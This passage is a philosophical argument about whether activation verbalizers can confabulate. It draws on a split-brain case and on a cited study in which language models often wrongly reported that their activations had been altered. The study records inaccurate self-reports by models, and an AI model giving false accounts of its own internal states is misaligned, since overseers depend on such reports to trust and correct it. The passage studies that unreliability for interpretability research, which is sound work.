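A verbalizer can confabulate only if its text can be false. A text that is only a natural sign of the activation can't be false. So if verbalizers confabulate, something other than causation must give their texts content that can be false.

Psychologists use the term "confabulation" about people, who mean what they say. Šekrst and Geld describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Researchers showed a chicken claw to the hemisphere that controls speech and a snow scene to the other one. The patient's left hand then picked out a picture of a shovel. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, and the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. This explanation was false, and we can say so without a theory of signs because the patient was using English to explain a choice.

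A language model's report about itself can misidentify what caused it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked four open models to detect whether their activations had been altered. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and used only the prompt to push the model toward a concept. The models frequently reported an alteration in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases.

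Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports of altered activations track something unusual in the model's state, not alterations in particular. If a report's causes determined its content, "my activations were altered" would mean only that something was unusual, and the models would have been right. Singh and colleagues instead interpret the reports by what the words mean in English and the question the models were asked, so they count the reports as errors. They also warn that a state that merely varies with another "is not thereby *about* it".

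A defender of the natural-sign answer can accept the first horn of the dilemma and stop using the word "confabulation". Researchers could continue to study verbalizers much as before, measuring how strongly each phrase indicates each fact. But the defender would also have to give up the claim that a verbalizer explains anything in plain English. The phrase "softening bad news" would be evidence about bad news only to the extent that its track record showed, and researchers would have to establish that record for each phrase, as they do for each feature of a sparse autoencoder.

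People who accept the second horn of the dilemma can still read the text as English and call its false claims "confabulation", but they can't use the text's causal origin as a reason to believe it, because the activation causes false phrases as well as true ones. They would need evidence that texts with a certain content are usually true, and researchers have so far collected such evidence mainly for claims about the input.

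Accepting the second horn also means deciding whether the text is about the passage that the target model read or about the model's activation. The published confabulation rates compare texts with the passage. If the target model had confused trademarks with copyright while reading the passage, a text that mentioned copyright would count as a confabulation, even though it correctly described the activation.
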